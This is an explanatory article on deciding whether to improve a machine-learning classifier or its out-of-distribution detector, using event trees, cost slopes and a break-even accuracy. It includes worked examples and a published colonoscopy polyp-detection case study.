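# Better classifier or better detector: using the sensitivity of system risk to decide where to spend development effort

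## The system and its expected cost

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It might assign a photograph to a species or a scanned envelope to a postal code. Engineers usually build one by machine learning, fitting the program to many labelled examples. The classifier tends to be accurate on inputs that resemble the examples and less accurate on others, but it returns an answer for both. Many systems therefore add a detector, which flags inputs that look unlike the training examples, and a fallback, which handles the flagged inputs. The fallback can be a human expert or a simple mechanism such as an emergency brake.

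Mail sorting has run on roughly this plan for decades. Machines at the United States Postal Service (USPS) try to read the address on each piece of mail. If every computer method fails, USPS sends an image of the address to a remote encoding centre, where an operator types it in. In the 1990s the machines could read fewer than half of the addresses. By 2024, according to USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone*, they could read about 99 percent, and only one of the 55 centres open at the peak remained. That centre still received about 2.3 million images a day, or about 3,000 per employee, so the fallback still costs money. A misread address that no operator sees also costs money, because the letter goes to the wrong town.

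Suppose such a system has one development team and one budget. The team could improve the reader, so that it misreads fewer addresses, or improve the check that selects which envelopes go to an operator. Which improvement would lower the total cost more?

Engineers of safety-critical systems face the same choice with more at stake. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the accuracy target for a learned component as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the error rate that remains, and the cost of mitigating errors elsewhere in the design. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, quantify such a choice for a system that finds polyps in colonoscopy images. They first write the expected cost of the whole system as a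 function of each part's accuracy, then see which accuracy affects the cost more.

### Familiar and shifted inputs

An input is familiar (in-distribution) if it resembles the classifier's training data and shifted (out-of-distribution, or OOD) if it doesn't. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader for the European market. For that reader, a Chinese sign is a shifted input, and so is a European sign so rare that it hardly appears in the training images. Ordinary signs also become shifted inputs at night if all the training images were taken in daytime, and a camera that begins to blur, or fog thicker than the designers planned for, can have the same effect.

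The shift rate p is the share of inputs in use that are shifted. The classifier's accuracy is a_in on familiar inputs and a_out on shifted ones, so its overall accuracy in use is (1 − p) a_in + p a_out.

The usual test measures only a_in. Developers set aside a random part of the data they have collected, train on the rest, and report accuracy on the part they set aside. Because both parts come from the same collection, the test contains few shifted inputs or none, and a good score is almost no evidence about a_out, which can be much lower. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues trained a network on photographs from one context in NICO++, a collection of about 230,000 images sorted by context. The network was right 94 percent of the time on held-out images from the same context, but only between 24 and 27 percent of the time on images from five other contexts (autumn, grass, outdoor, rock and water).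 If a_in is 0.94 and a_out is 0.25, the test score is 94 percent however many inputs are shifted in use, but overall accuracy in use is about 87 percent if one input in ten is shifted and about 60 percent if half are.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, found a similar collapse in accuracy outside image recognition. Their classifier uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, a level that can harm salmon. On later years at the site where they trained it, the classifier was wrong on 7.3 percent of days. At ten other river stations, its error rate ranged from 33.6 to 82.8 percent.

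Part of the explanation is how training works. The National Academies note that a learning algorithm reaches a low average error by trading accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, so errors rise wherever the rare cases become common. Their example is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed in a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas.

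Two rates describe the detector. Its detection rate, t, is the share of shifted inputs that it flags (the true positive rate). Its pass rate, s, is the share of familiar inputs that it lets through (the true negative rate). Neither is enough to judge a detector alone, since a detector that flags everything has t = 1 and s = 0. A common summary is balanced accuracy, the average of the two, which is 0.5 for a detector that flags at random. The river study illustrates how one rate can change while the other does not. Yu and colleagues flagged any day whose measurements lay too far from the training data, and their rule flagged all ten new stations at every setting they tried. At the original site, the same settings flagged between 1.2 and 16.6 percent of days, so s ranged from about 0.99 to 0.83.

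Few detectors come near t = 1 in general. Misses are to be expected because a classifier learns only the features that help separate the categories in its training data. If a new kind of object differs from the known kinds in some other respect, the network may give it the same internal representation as a known object, and a detector that works from this representation cannot tell the two apart.

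### The event tree

The possible outcomes for each input form a tree with three levels. The input is either shifted, with probability p, or familiar. The detector either flags it or lets it through. The classifier is either right or wrong about it; for a flagged input, this refers to the answer the system would have used if the detector had let the input through. The tree therefore has eight paths, and the probability of each path is the product of the probabilities along it.

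Each path ends in a cost. Four costs are enough, if one assumes that the price of an outcome does not depend on whether the input was shifted:

- c_ok, when the system accepts a right answer;
- c_err, when it accepts a wrong answer;
- r_right, when the detector flags an input that the classifier had right;
- r_wrong, when the detector flags an input that the classifier had wrong.

The last two include the full cost of the fallback, which can exceed its nominal cost because reviewers, for example, make mistakes. In Yu and colleagues' illustrative example, a review costs 1 and a missed day of dangerous heat costs 100. If the reviewer is right 95 percent of the time, sending a dangerously hot day to review has an expected cost of 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6. Fallbacks in driving can also be risky. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024)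 observe that handing control back to a human driver can be hazardous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway.

c_err also combines different costs into one number. It is the average cost of the errors that the classifier actually makes, and on the same price list a miss costs 100 while a false alarm costs only 3. c_err is therefore 51.5 if half of the errors are misses, but 12.7 if one in ten is.

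With the costs in hand the formula follows in two steps. Take inputs on which the classifier's accuracy is a. Accepting one of them has the expected cost

A(a) = a c_ok + (1 − a) c_err,

and flagging one has the expected cost

F(a) = a r_right + (1 − a) r_wrong.

Now go up the tree. The detector flags a shifted input with probability t and accepts it with probability 1 − t, so a shifted input costs t F(a_out) + (1 − t) A(a_out) on average. It flags a familiar input with probability 1 − s and accepts it with probability s, so a familiar input costs (1 − s) F(a_in) + s A(a_in). Weighting the two by how often they occur gives the system risk, R, the expected cost per input:

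R = p[t F(a_out) + (1 − t) A(a_out)] + (1 − p)[(1 − s) F(a_in) + s A(a_in)].

This form is correct only if, within each branch, the classifier's errors are independent of the detector's verdict. Among shifted inputs, for instance, the classifier must be right as often on those that the detector flags as on those that it lets through. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues warn that this may or may not hold. Their own tree allows for a separate accuracy at each combination of input and verdict, which is safer but requires more data. (Retraining the classifier can also change how well the detector works, which is a different kind of dependence.)

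Outside machine learning, safety engineers have long assessed hazards by their likelihood and consequences, and the event tree comes from the same tradition. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) contains an influential early use of event trees. Each tree in the study starts from an initiating event, such as a broken coolant pipe, and branches on whether each safety system works. The study's analysts adapted the method from the decision trees used in business analysis. They changed the name because reactor safety systems are largely automatic, so there are few decisions to show. In the system described here, the initiating event is a shifted input and the safety system is the detector.

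The reactor study is also an example of how a tree can have the right branches but poor numbers on them. Thomas Wellock, the commission's historian, recounts in NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* that an outside review praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The commission disavowed the study's executive summary, and interest in the method revived only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which involved the kinds of failure the study had identified as important.

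For a learned component, the numbers also depend on what people do with its output. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025; the acronym stands for "as low as reasonably practicable") points out that an unreliable model poses no risk beyond its development cost if nobody uses it. The paper therefore attaches costs to the decisions that a model triggers, as the tree does here. R is therefore a property of the classifier, the detector and the fallback in one setting, and the same classifier can have a low R in one hospital and a high R in another.

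### A small example

In this example, an accepted answer costs 0 if it is right and 100 if it is wrong. Every flagged input costs 10, whether or not the classifier was right about it, as would be the case with a fallback that charges a flat fee and makes no errors. One input in ten is shifted, so p = 0.1. The classifier is right on 95 percent of familiar inputs and 50 percent of shifted ones. The detector flags 80 percent of shifted inputs and accepts 90 percent of familiar ones, so t = 0.8 and s = 0.9.

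Flagging always costs F = 10. Accepting a shifted input costs A(0.5) = 50 on average, and accepting a familiar one costs A(0.95) = 5. Hence

R = 0.1 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50) + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5) = 1.80 + 4.95 = 6.75.

The eight paths show where the 6.75 comes from.

| Input | Detector | Classifier | Probability | Cost | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | flags | right | 0.0400 | 10 | 0.400 |
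| Shifted | flags | wrong | 0.0400 | 10 | 0.400 |
| Shifted | lets through | right | 0.0100 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted | lets through | wrong | 0.0100 | 100 | 1.000 |
| Familiar | flags | right | 0.0855 | 10 | 0.855 |
| Familiar | flags | wrong | 0.0045 | 10 | 0.045 |
| Familiar | lets through | right | 0.7695 | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar | lets through | wrong | 0.0405 | 100 | 4.050 |

Using the detector gives a lower expected cost than treating every input the same way. The expected cost would be 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.5 if every input went to the classifier, and 10 if every input went to the fallback.

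The expected cost of a shifted input is 18, compared with 5.5 for a familiar one, but familiar inputs account for most of the total because there are nine times as many of them. The largest entry in the table, 4.05, is 60 percent of R and comes from familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the detector lets through. A detector that perfectly distinguished shifted inputs from familiar ones would still let these through.

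That entry depends heavily on the independence condition. If the 10 percent of familiar inputs that the detector flags included half of the classifier's errors on familiar inputs, the entry would drop from 4.05 to 2.25 and R from 6.75 to 4.95, with p, a_in, a_out, t and s unchanged.

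## How risk changes with each accuracy

A development team can try to raise any of the four accuracies in the formula for R: the detector's t and s, and the classifier's a_out and a_in. The slope of R in one of them is the rate at which R changes as that accuracy rises, with the other three, the shift rate and the costs held fixed. This is a partial derivative, written ∂R/∂t for the detection rate. A negative slope means that raising the accuracy lowers the expected cost. Accuracies run from 0 to 1, so raising one by a percentage point changes R by a hundredth of the slope.

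### The four slopes

The detection rate appears only in the part of R that deals with shifted inputs, p[t F(a_out) + (1 − t) A(a_out)]. Collecting the terms in t turns this into p A(a_out) − t p[A(a_out) − F(a_out)], which is a straight line in t, so

∂R/∂t = −p[A(a_out) − F(a_out)].

When the detector catches one more shifted input, the system flags that input instead of accepting it. The bracket is the resulting reduction in expected loss, and it is multiplied by p because only a share p of inputs are shifted. In the small example, accepting a shifted input gives an average loss of 50 and flagging it gives a loss of 10, so the slope is −0.1 × 40 = −4. Raising t from 0.80 to 0.81 lowers R from 6.75 to 6.71.

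The same steps on the familiar branch give the slope in the pass rate:

∂R/∂s = −(1 − p)[F(a_in) − A(a_in)].

Each additional familiar input that the detector lets through avoids the fallback's loss of 10 but adds an expected loss of 5 from errors. This reduces the loss by only 5 per input, but nine in ten inputs are familiar, so the slope is −0.9 × 5 = −4.5, a little steeper than the slope in t.

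When a better classifier turns a wrong answer into a right one, the saving depends on what the detector did with the input. If the system accepted the answer, the saving is c_err − c_ok, the full difference between a wrong answer and a right one. If the detector flagged the input, the saving is only r_wrong − r_right, the difference in what the fallback costs. Hence

∂R/∂a_out = −p[(1 − t)(c_err − c_ok) + t(r_wrong − r_right)],

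∂R/∂a_in = −(1 − p)[s(c_err − c_ok) + (1 − s)(r_wrong − r_right)].

The example has a flat fee for flagged inputs, so r_wrong − r_right is zero and the classifier's accuracy affects risk only on accepted inputs. The slope in a_out is −0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = −2, because the detector already diverts four in five shifted inputs and the classifier's answers on those don't change the risk. The slope in a_in is −0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = −81, because 81 percent of all inputs are familiar and accepted, and correcting an error on one of them saves 100.

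The difference r_wrong − r_right can even be negative. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues credit their system with $50 whenever it flags an image that the classifier would have got wrong, because such an image is worth adding to the training data. The system receives this credit less often when the classifier is more accurate.

### The break-even accuracy

Both detector slopes depend on whether accepting an input costs more than flagging it. To find where the two cost the same, set A(a) equal to F(a):

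a c_ok + (1 − a) c_err = a r_right + (1 − a) r_wrong,

and move the terms in a to one side and those in 1 − a to the other:

(1 − a)(c_err − r_wrong) = a(r_right − c_ok).

On the left is what the fallback saves on inputs that the classifier would get wrong, and on the right is what it wastes on inputs that the classifier would get right. If both differences are positive, as they normally are, the two sides balance at

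a* = (c_err − r_wrong) / [(c_err − r_wrong) + (r_right − c_ok)].

This is the break-even accuracy. In the example it is 90 / (90 + 10) = 0.9. Writing K for the denominator, which is 100 here, gives A(a) − F(a) = K(a* − a), and the detector slopes become

∂R/∂t = −pK(a* − a_out) and ∂R/∂s = −(1 − p)K(a_in − a*).

So a higher detection rate lowers the expected cost only if a_out is below a*. Suppose the classifier is right on 92 percent of shifted inputs. Accepting one then has an expected cost of 8, flagging it still costs 10, and the slope of R in t is +0.2. Improving the detector from t = 0.8 to a perfect 1.0 would therefore raise R by 0.04.

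*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that engineers should judge a monitor by how well it discards incorrect predictions. In the paper's experiments, very good scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors by those scores did not identify the one that caught errors best.

The break-even accuracy a* corresponds to the threshold in C. K. Chow's 1970 rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes the rule for the case where an error has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and declining has a loss of c. The classifier should answer only if its probability of being right exceeds 1 − c, which is also the value of a* under these losses. Chow's rule applies to one input at a time,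 whereas the detector slopes compare a* with the average accuracy over all shifted or all familiar inputs. As the paper notes, using the rule requires knowing only whether the probability exceeds the threshold, so with c = 0.2 it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Similarly, the sign of a detector slope depends only on whether the accuracy is above or below a*. The slope's size depends on how far the accuracy is from a*, so a team that wants to compare slopes has to measure the accuracy itself.

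Since a* depends only on costs, a change in costs can reverse a slope even if neither component changes. *Removable Defects* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about when an automated system should escalate a task: the right threshold depends on economics, and engineers should build the system so that they can adjust the threshold when costs change. In the small example, a* equals 1 − 10/c_err. The classifier's 50 percent accuracy on shifted inputs is below a* only if an accepted error costs more than 20, and its 95 percent accuracy on familiar inputs is above a* only if an accepted error costs less than 200. A better detector is therefore worth developing only if the cost of an accepted error is between 20 and 200. Below 20, the system should accept everything, and above 200, it should send everything to the fallback.

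### Straight lines and interactions

R changes linearly with each of the four accuracies when the other three are held fixed. The first percentage point of detection rate reduces R as much as the last, and the slope in t is −4 whether t is 0.3 or 0.9. R is linear in each accuracy because each appears at most once along any path through the tree, either as itself or as one minus itself. A formula with this property is called multilinear. Leonelli, Görgen and Smith (2015), in *Sensitivity analysis, multilinearity and beyond*, prove the equivalent result for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another.

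Risk is not linear in a probability that appears twice on the same path. Leonelli (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis beyond linearity*, gives the example of a player who tosses a coin again if it lands heads. If heads has probability θ, two heads have probability θ², which is not linear in θ. Risk would also be nonlinear in a system that classifies two independent photographs of every object and errs only if both answers are wrong. If each answer is correct with probability a and an error costs 100, the expected cost is 100(1 − a)², whose slope is −10 when a is 0.95 but only −4 when a is 0.98.

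Linearity also fails for conditional measures. A hospital might care about the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is about 6.1 percent in the small example. That share is a ratio of two linear functions of t, and it falls faster at high detection rates than at low ones (the slope is about −0.056 when t is near 1 and −0.044 when t is near 0). A team that uses such a measure instead of R therefore can't assume that a slope calculated at one point holds at others.

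For R itself, all the curvature comes from pairs of accuracies. There are six pairs, and four of them have no interaction because no path through the tree contains both members. The two that remain have the second derivatives

∂²R/∂t∂a_out = pK and ∂²R/∂s∂a_in = −(1 − p)K,

which are 10 and −90 in the example.

The positive sign for t and a_out means that improving either one makes improving the other less valuable. If a_out rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the slope in t shrinks from −4 to −2, because the classifier makes fewer errors on the inputs that the detector misses. Raising a_out by 0.2 alone lowers risk by 0.4, as does raising t by 0.1 alone. Doing both lowers risk by 0.6 rather than 0.8, because the better classifier already avoids some of the errors that the better detector would catch.

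On familiar inputs, improving either component makes improving the other more valuable. If a_in rises from 0.95 to 0.97, the slope in s steepens from −4.5 to −6.3, because sending a familiar input to the fallback is a bigger waste when the classifier is more reliable. Raising s from 0.90 to 0.95 steepens the slope in a_in from −81 to −85.5, because more of the classifier's right answers reach the user.

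Because t does not interact with s, and a_in does not interact with a_out, the slopes give the exact reduction in risk for a project of any size that changes only the detector or only the classifier. They are approximate for a project that changes both.

### The unit of improvement

A slope measures how much risk falls per percentage point of accuracy, but not how hard that point is to gain. By slope alone, accuracy on familiar inputs is by far the best target in the example, at −81 compared with −4.5, −4 and −2 for the others. But the classifier is wrong on only 5 percent of familiar inputs, so gaining one point there means removing a fifth of its errors. On shifted inputs, where it is wrong half of the time, gaining one point means removing a fiftieth.

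An alternative is to calculate how much risk would fall if the team halved each error rate separately. A third option is to calculate the average reduction in risk for each input on which the team fixes an error.

| Accuracy | Slope | Saving from one point | Saving from halving the error rate | Saving per input put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, t | −4 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 40 |
| Pass rate, s | −4.5 | 0.045 | 0.225 | 5 |
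| Accuracy on shifted inputs, a_out | −2 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 20 |
| Accuracy on familiar inputs, a_in | −81 | 0.81 | 2.025 | 90 |

Accuracy on familiar inputs ranks first in every column. Its value is 18 times the runner-up's per point, about four times per halving and a little over twice per input. The other three accuracies are in a different order in each column. For example, accuracy on shifted inputs ranks last per point but second per halving.

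The improvement that reduces risk most can also depend on whether we compare gains of one percentage point or halved error rates. If the classifier were already right on 99 percent of familiar inputs, one more point there would still reduce risk by 0.81, more than a point anywhere else. But halving its error rate on those inputs would reduce risk by only about 0.4, less than the 0.5 from halving the error rate on shifted inputs.

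Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, give an example from another field in which the best choice depends on whether sensitivity is measured per unit of probability or per sample. A vehicle has to cross a grid with five types of terrain, each with its own probability of slipping. The team has estimated these probabilities from samples and must decide which terrain to sample next. Per unit of slipping probability, the expected travel time is most sensitive to terrain 4, with a slope of 22.96 compared with 16.00 for terrain 1. But the team already has 60 samples from terrain 4 and only 12 from terrain 1, so one more sample from terrain 4 should lower the upper bound on travel time by only 0.07 steps, compared with 2.74 for terrain 1. Badings and colleagues therefore choose terrain 1.

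They used a sample as the unit because that was what the team could buy. For a classifier or detector, the natural unit is likewise whatever the development budget buys at a roughly steady rate, which need not be a percentage point of accuracy.

### Ways to compute the slopes

For a tree with eight paths, pencil and paper are enough. Larger trees call for other methods, and the simplest is finite differences: calculate R, raise one accuracy slightly, calculate R again and divide the change by the size of the step. Usually the step has to be small for the answer to be accurate. Here any step will do, because R is linear in each accuracy. In the example, raising t all the way from 0.8 to 1.0 lowers R from 6.75 to 5.95, and −0.8 / 0.2 = −4. (Sampling all the inputs at random together is a different exercise, and according to *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (2013) it gives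 little insight into the effect of any particular one.)

A sweep calculates R at every point of a grid. It takes more work, but it also shows whether the effect of one accuracy changes as another rises. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues sweep over classifier accuracy and detector accuracy to compare their effects on risk, and mention that the derivative of the tree gives the same information in general. For their other sensitivity tests, they built an artificial detector that flags inputs at random, at rates set to give any chosen t and s. They ran it at the 55 combinations of t and s, in steps of 0.1, that do better than chance. An artificial detector makes it easy to cover the whole grid, but its random verdicts are necessarily independent of the classifier's errors, and a real detector's may not be.

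Finite differences need two evaluations of the formula for each parameter, so they become slow with thousands of parameters. *You Only Derive Once (YODO)* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2022) instead uses automatic differentiation, the technique used to train neural networks. The computer evaluates the formula once, recording each arithmetic step, and then works backwards through the record with the chain rule. This gives every slope in about the time of two evaluations. On a network that models the risk of humanitarian disasters, the method computed all the sensitivity measures for 183 parameters in 0.055 seconds.

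These methods all give the slope of R with respect to an accuracy, but a team never sets an accuracy directly. It chooses an architecture, an image size or a training set, and the accuracy results from those choices. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, searched over design choices for a system in which the classifier is an object detector and a flag triggers braking. They rejected gradient methods because some of their options were categories, such as the type of detector, which have no derivative. Each trial also required training two neural networks, and training the same design twice gives different results. They used Bayesian optimization instead, which fits a statistical model to the designs tried so far and uses it to pick the next one. The best design cut risk by 42.3 percent without using more computing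 time than the original system.

#### Systems that act over time

Some systems cannot be drawn as a tree because they return to an earlier state. Suppose that whenever the detector flags a camera frame, the system takes a new frame at a cost of k and starts again. If every frame is familiar and the frames are independent, the expected cost x satisfies

x = sA + (1 − s)(k + x).

The solution is x = A + k(1 − s)/s, and its slope in s is −k/s². The slope is about −1.2k when s is 0.9 and −4k when s is 0.5. The line has become a curve because an input can now pass through the detector any number of times.

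A system that moves between states with fixed probabilities is a Markov chain, and if some of the probabilities are symbols, like s here, it is a parametric Markov chain. Heck, Spel and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Descent for Randomized Controllers under Partial Observability*, show how to find the slopes when the chain is large. Let x be the list of expected costs from each state, r the list of costs that the states themselves incur, and P the table of transition probabilities. Then x = r + Px. With r fixed, differentiating both sides with respect to a parameter gives

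∂x = (∂P)x + P ∂x, or (I − P)∂x = (∂P)x,

where I is the identity matrix. Solving for x as a formula first, as in the camera example, is hopeless for a large chain, because the formula can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Heck and colleagues put in the current numbers before they solve anything. They then need one set of linear equations for the costs and one more for each parameter. Badings and colleagues reduce the work further with an algorithm that finds only the steepest few slopes, and report results for models with more than a million states.

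Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026), in *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, use simulation instead of the equations. They simulate many runs of the system, multiply the outcome of each run by the derivative of the logarithm of that run's probability, and average the results. To estimate the slope in t in the small example, we divide the cost of each flagged shifted input by 0.8, divide the cost of each missed one by −0.2, count zero for familiar inputs, and average. Flagged shifted inputs make up 8 percent of all inputs and cost 10 each, while missed ones make up 2 percent and cost 50 on average. The expected result is 0.08 × 10/0.8 − 0.02 × 50/0.2 = 1 − 5 = −4, as before. The method doesn't require a table of every state, and its estimate is right on average under mild conditions. The estimate does contain random noise, which shrinks as the number of runs grows.

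### From slopes to a budget

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues compare the savings from equal increases in classifier accuracy and detector accuracy, and conclude that working on the component with the larger saving is "the most effective use of development resources". If the same money buys the same number of accuracy points in either component, the one with the steeper slope gives the larger saving, because the saving is the slope times the number of points. The conclusion follows only if six conditions hold.

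1. Each component's accuracy is a single dial. In the tree, each component has two accuracies, and a gain in one is not worth the same as a gain in the other. One extra point of overall classifier accuracy saves 0.90 in the small example if it comes entirely from familiar inputs, but 0.20 if it comes entirely from shifted ones. Errors differ too: at the prices in Yu and colleagues' river example, removing a miss saves 100 but removing a false alarm saves only 3.

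2. The improvement is small. Large improvements to both components at once bring in the interactions. A slope also contains no information about how much room is left, and accuracy on familiar inputs can rise by at most five points in the example. Reliability engineers have several importance measures that separate the value of a small improvement from the value of a perfect component.

3. A point costs the same in both components. If it doesn't, the team should compare savings per dollar. A point of a_in saves 18 times as much as a point of s in the example, so it is the better purchase unless it costs more than 18 times as much.

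4. One component can change while the other stays the same. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues note that a better network may also make shifted inputs easier to detect. Yuhas and Easwaran describe a less welcome link: when the two components share a processor, a slower and more accurate detector can make the classifier miss its deadline.

5. The team knows the shift rate, the costs and the current accuracies. If the shift rate in the example were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the slope in t would double to −8 while the slope in s would fall to −4, and the two would change places.

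6. Expected cost is the right thing to minimize. R treats one loss of a million exactly like ten thousand losses of 100, and a hospital or a regulator may not.

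## A published comparison: finding polyps in colonoscopy images

Polyps are growths on the lining of the bowel. Some turn into cancer, so doctors look for them with a camera on a flexible tube and remove the ones they find. Software can help by marking polyps on the camera image, but it can also miss them. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues used this task to ask whether a better classifier or a better detector would reduce system risk more. They published a journal version of the study in *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* in 2026.

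The comparison takes up only a few paragraphs of the paper, whose main aim is to estimate a network's accuracy during use, when the correct answers aren't available. The method estimates the shift rate from how often the detector flags an input, then combines that rate with accuracies measured beforehand. On five image collections, the estimated accuracy was typically within 0.01 to 0.1 of the true accuracy. This was often better than quoting the accuracy on familiar images by a factor of ten or more when shifted images were common, but no better when they were rare.

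The study uses two event trees. The first describes a system that accepts every answer, and its two levels are whether the input is shifted and whether the network is right. The second adds a level for the detector's output, which gives the eight paths described earlier.

A tree like this can start from any event that engineers can build a detector for. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues mention adversarial attacks, which are inputs altered to fool a network, and prompts that break the rules set for a language model. For such prompts, the detector would be a guardrail, a filter that flags forbidden prompts before the model answers them. They propose these uses but test only shifted images. They also warn that using a separate tree for each kind of event would assume the events are independent, which they may not be. For example, a shift in the data can cause a system to treat some group of people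 unfairly.

### The network, the images and the detectors

The network, DeepLabV3+, is a segmentation model, which labels each pixel as polyp or not polyp. The tree uses a single right-or-wrong result for each image, so Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues compare the region the network marks with the true outline of the polyp. They divide the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover, and count the answer as right if the result is above 0.5.

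This is a fairly strict test. Suppose the polyp and the marked region each cover 100 pixels and overlap on 60 of them. Together they cover 140 pixels, so the ratio is 0.43 and the image counts as an error, even though a doctor looking at the screen would probably still notice the polyp.

The images come from several medical centres with different equipment. The network classified 87 percent of held-out images from the training collection correctly. Its accuracy on three other collections was 71 percent (CVC-Clinic), 74 percent (EndoCV2020) and 33 percent (ETIS-Larib). So a_in is 0.87, but a_out has no single value. On shifted inputs, the classifier would be mediocre at a hospital whose images resemble EndoCV2020 and nearly useless at one whose images resemble ETIS-Larib.

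For the detector, the study compared six published methods, five of which have results on polyps. The best method, which measures how far an image lies from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation, had a balanced accuracy of 0.75. A method based on the network's raw output scores reached 0.74, and the other three scored between 0.55 and 0.59, not much better than flagging at random. Results on other kinds of image were a poor guide to these scores. A method that estimates how probable an image is under a model of the training data reached 0.89 on Office-31, a collection of photographs of office objects, but only 0.55 on polyps.

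Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues simulated a system in use by feeding it images in batches of 1 to 64. Each batch contained only familiar images or only shifted ones, because they reasoned that shifts that matter in practice come in clusters. This is plausible for a hospital, where a new camera changes every later image. Larger batches also made the detectors more accurate.

### The price list

The study gives each outcome a cost per patient in US dollars.

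| Outcome | Symbol | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The system accepts a right answer | c_ok | $635 |
| The detector flags an image that the network had wrong | r_wrong | $1,905 |
| The detector flags an image that the network had right | r_right | $1,955 |
| The system accepts a wrong answer | c_err | $6,735 |

Every outcome includes $635 for the endoscopy. A missed polyp adds a lifetime cost of $6,100. When the detector flags an image, a clinician examines it. Clinicians miss polyps too, so a flagged image adds $1,320, the probability of a clinician's miss times its cost. This implies the clinician misses about 22 percent of polyps. The $50 difference between the two middle rows is the credit for an image worth adding to the training data.

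The break-even accuracy follows from the formula in the previous section:

a* = (6,735 − 1,905) / [(6,735 − 1,905) + (1,955 − 635)] = 4,830 / 6,150 = 0.785.

This is almost exactly the clinician's own accuracy, 78 percent, because the table does not count the clinician's time. Flagging an image therefore only replaces one imperfect reader with another, and it helps whenever the clinician is the more accurate of the two. The network is more accurate than the clinician on familiar images and less accurate on all three shifted collections, though by less than five points on EndoCV2020.

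Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues say they drew largely on real American figures but intend the table mainly as an illustration. The figures come from *The impact of detection and treatment on lifetime medical costs* (Howard, Tangka and colleagues, 2009), which used cancer registry and Medicare data on people aged 65 and over. It estimated patients' lifetime medical costs after screening had found a polyp or an early cancer, and what those costs would have been if the growth had gone unnoticed. The estimates begin at detection, so they exclude the cost of screening.

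Medical spending is an odd measure of harm to patients. Howard and colleagues found that removing polyps saves money in younger patients but treating early-stage cancer increases lifetime costs, so by this measure missing an early cancer could count as a saving. A hospital that wanted R to reflect harm to patients would have to set its own price on a missed growth, probably much higher than $6,100.

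The table also has no row for marking a polyp where there is none, which can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. And it combines costs per patient with accuracies per image. A colonoscopy produces many images, so a polyp the network misses in one frame may be obvious in the next. Charging $6,100 for each wrong image therefore overstates what the network's errors would cost in a clinic.

### Compared with always using a clinician

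A hospital can have a clinician examine everything instead of using the software. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues put the cost of this at $1,925 per patient and treat it as the maximum tolerable risk, since a system that costs more is not worth using. In their plot of risk against shift rate, the system exceeded this limit at a shift rate of about 0.4 without the detector and about 0.9 with it.

So on these prices the detector greatly widens the range of conditions in which the software is worth having. But both crossing points average over very different kinds of shift. Putting the accuracy for each collection into the formula for R gives a separate crossing point for each. (These figures and the slopes below do not appear in the paper, which reports only the combined curves.)

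| Shifted images resemble | a_out | Crossing without a detector | Crossing with t = s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETIS-Larib | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| CVC-Clinic | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| EndoCV2020 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Without a detector, the published crossing is at 0.4, which lies within the range in the third column and corresponds to an a_out of about 0.67. If a hospital's shifted images were like those in ETIS-Larib, the network without a detector would no longer be worth using once 15 percent of images were shifted.

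The published crossing of 0.9 with the detector is higher than any value in the last column. One possible reason is that a balanced accuracy of 0.75 doesn't fix t and s separately. A detector that flags 98 percent of shifted images and lets through 52 percent of familiar ones also scores 0.75, and with an a_out of 0.67 it gives a crossing of 0.9. Another is that the detector may have judged images in batches, which makes it more accurate.

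A third possible reason is that the detector flags the network's errors more often than its right answers, which would violate the independence condition. The summary of Torpmann-Hagen's doctoral thesis in UiT's *Thesis Defense* (2026) suggests that this is part of the design. It describes the detectors as measuring how well the network can interpret an image, and treats this as a noisy indicator of whether the answer is right. Such a detector would leave fewer errors among the accepted images than the formula assumes, so the true risk would be lower.

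### The sweep over accuracies

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues write that developers of machine-learning systems often work ad hoc, and that a change that improves the network's test score can make the whole system worse. To replace this guesswork, they compare the two components by plotting the estimated risk against the accuracy of each.

In their plot, a given increase in detector accuracy lowers risk more than an equal increase in classifier accuracy, so they conclude that development effort is better spent on the detector. They do not give numerical values for the slopes.

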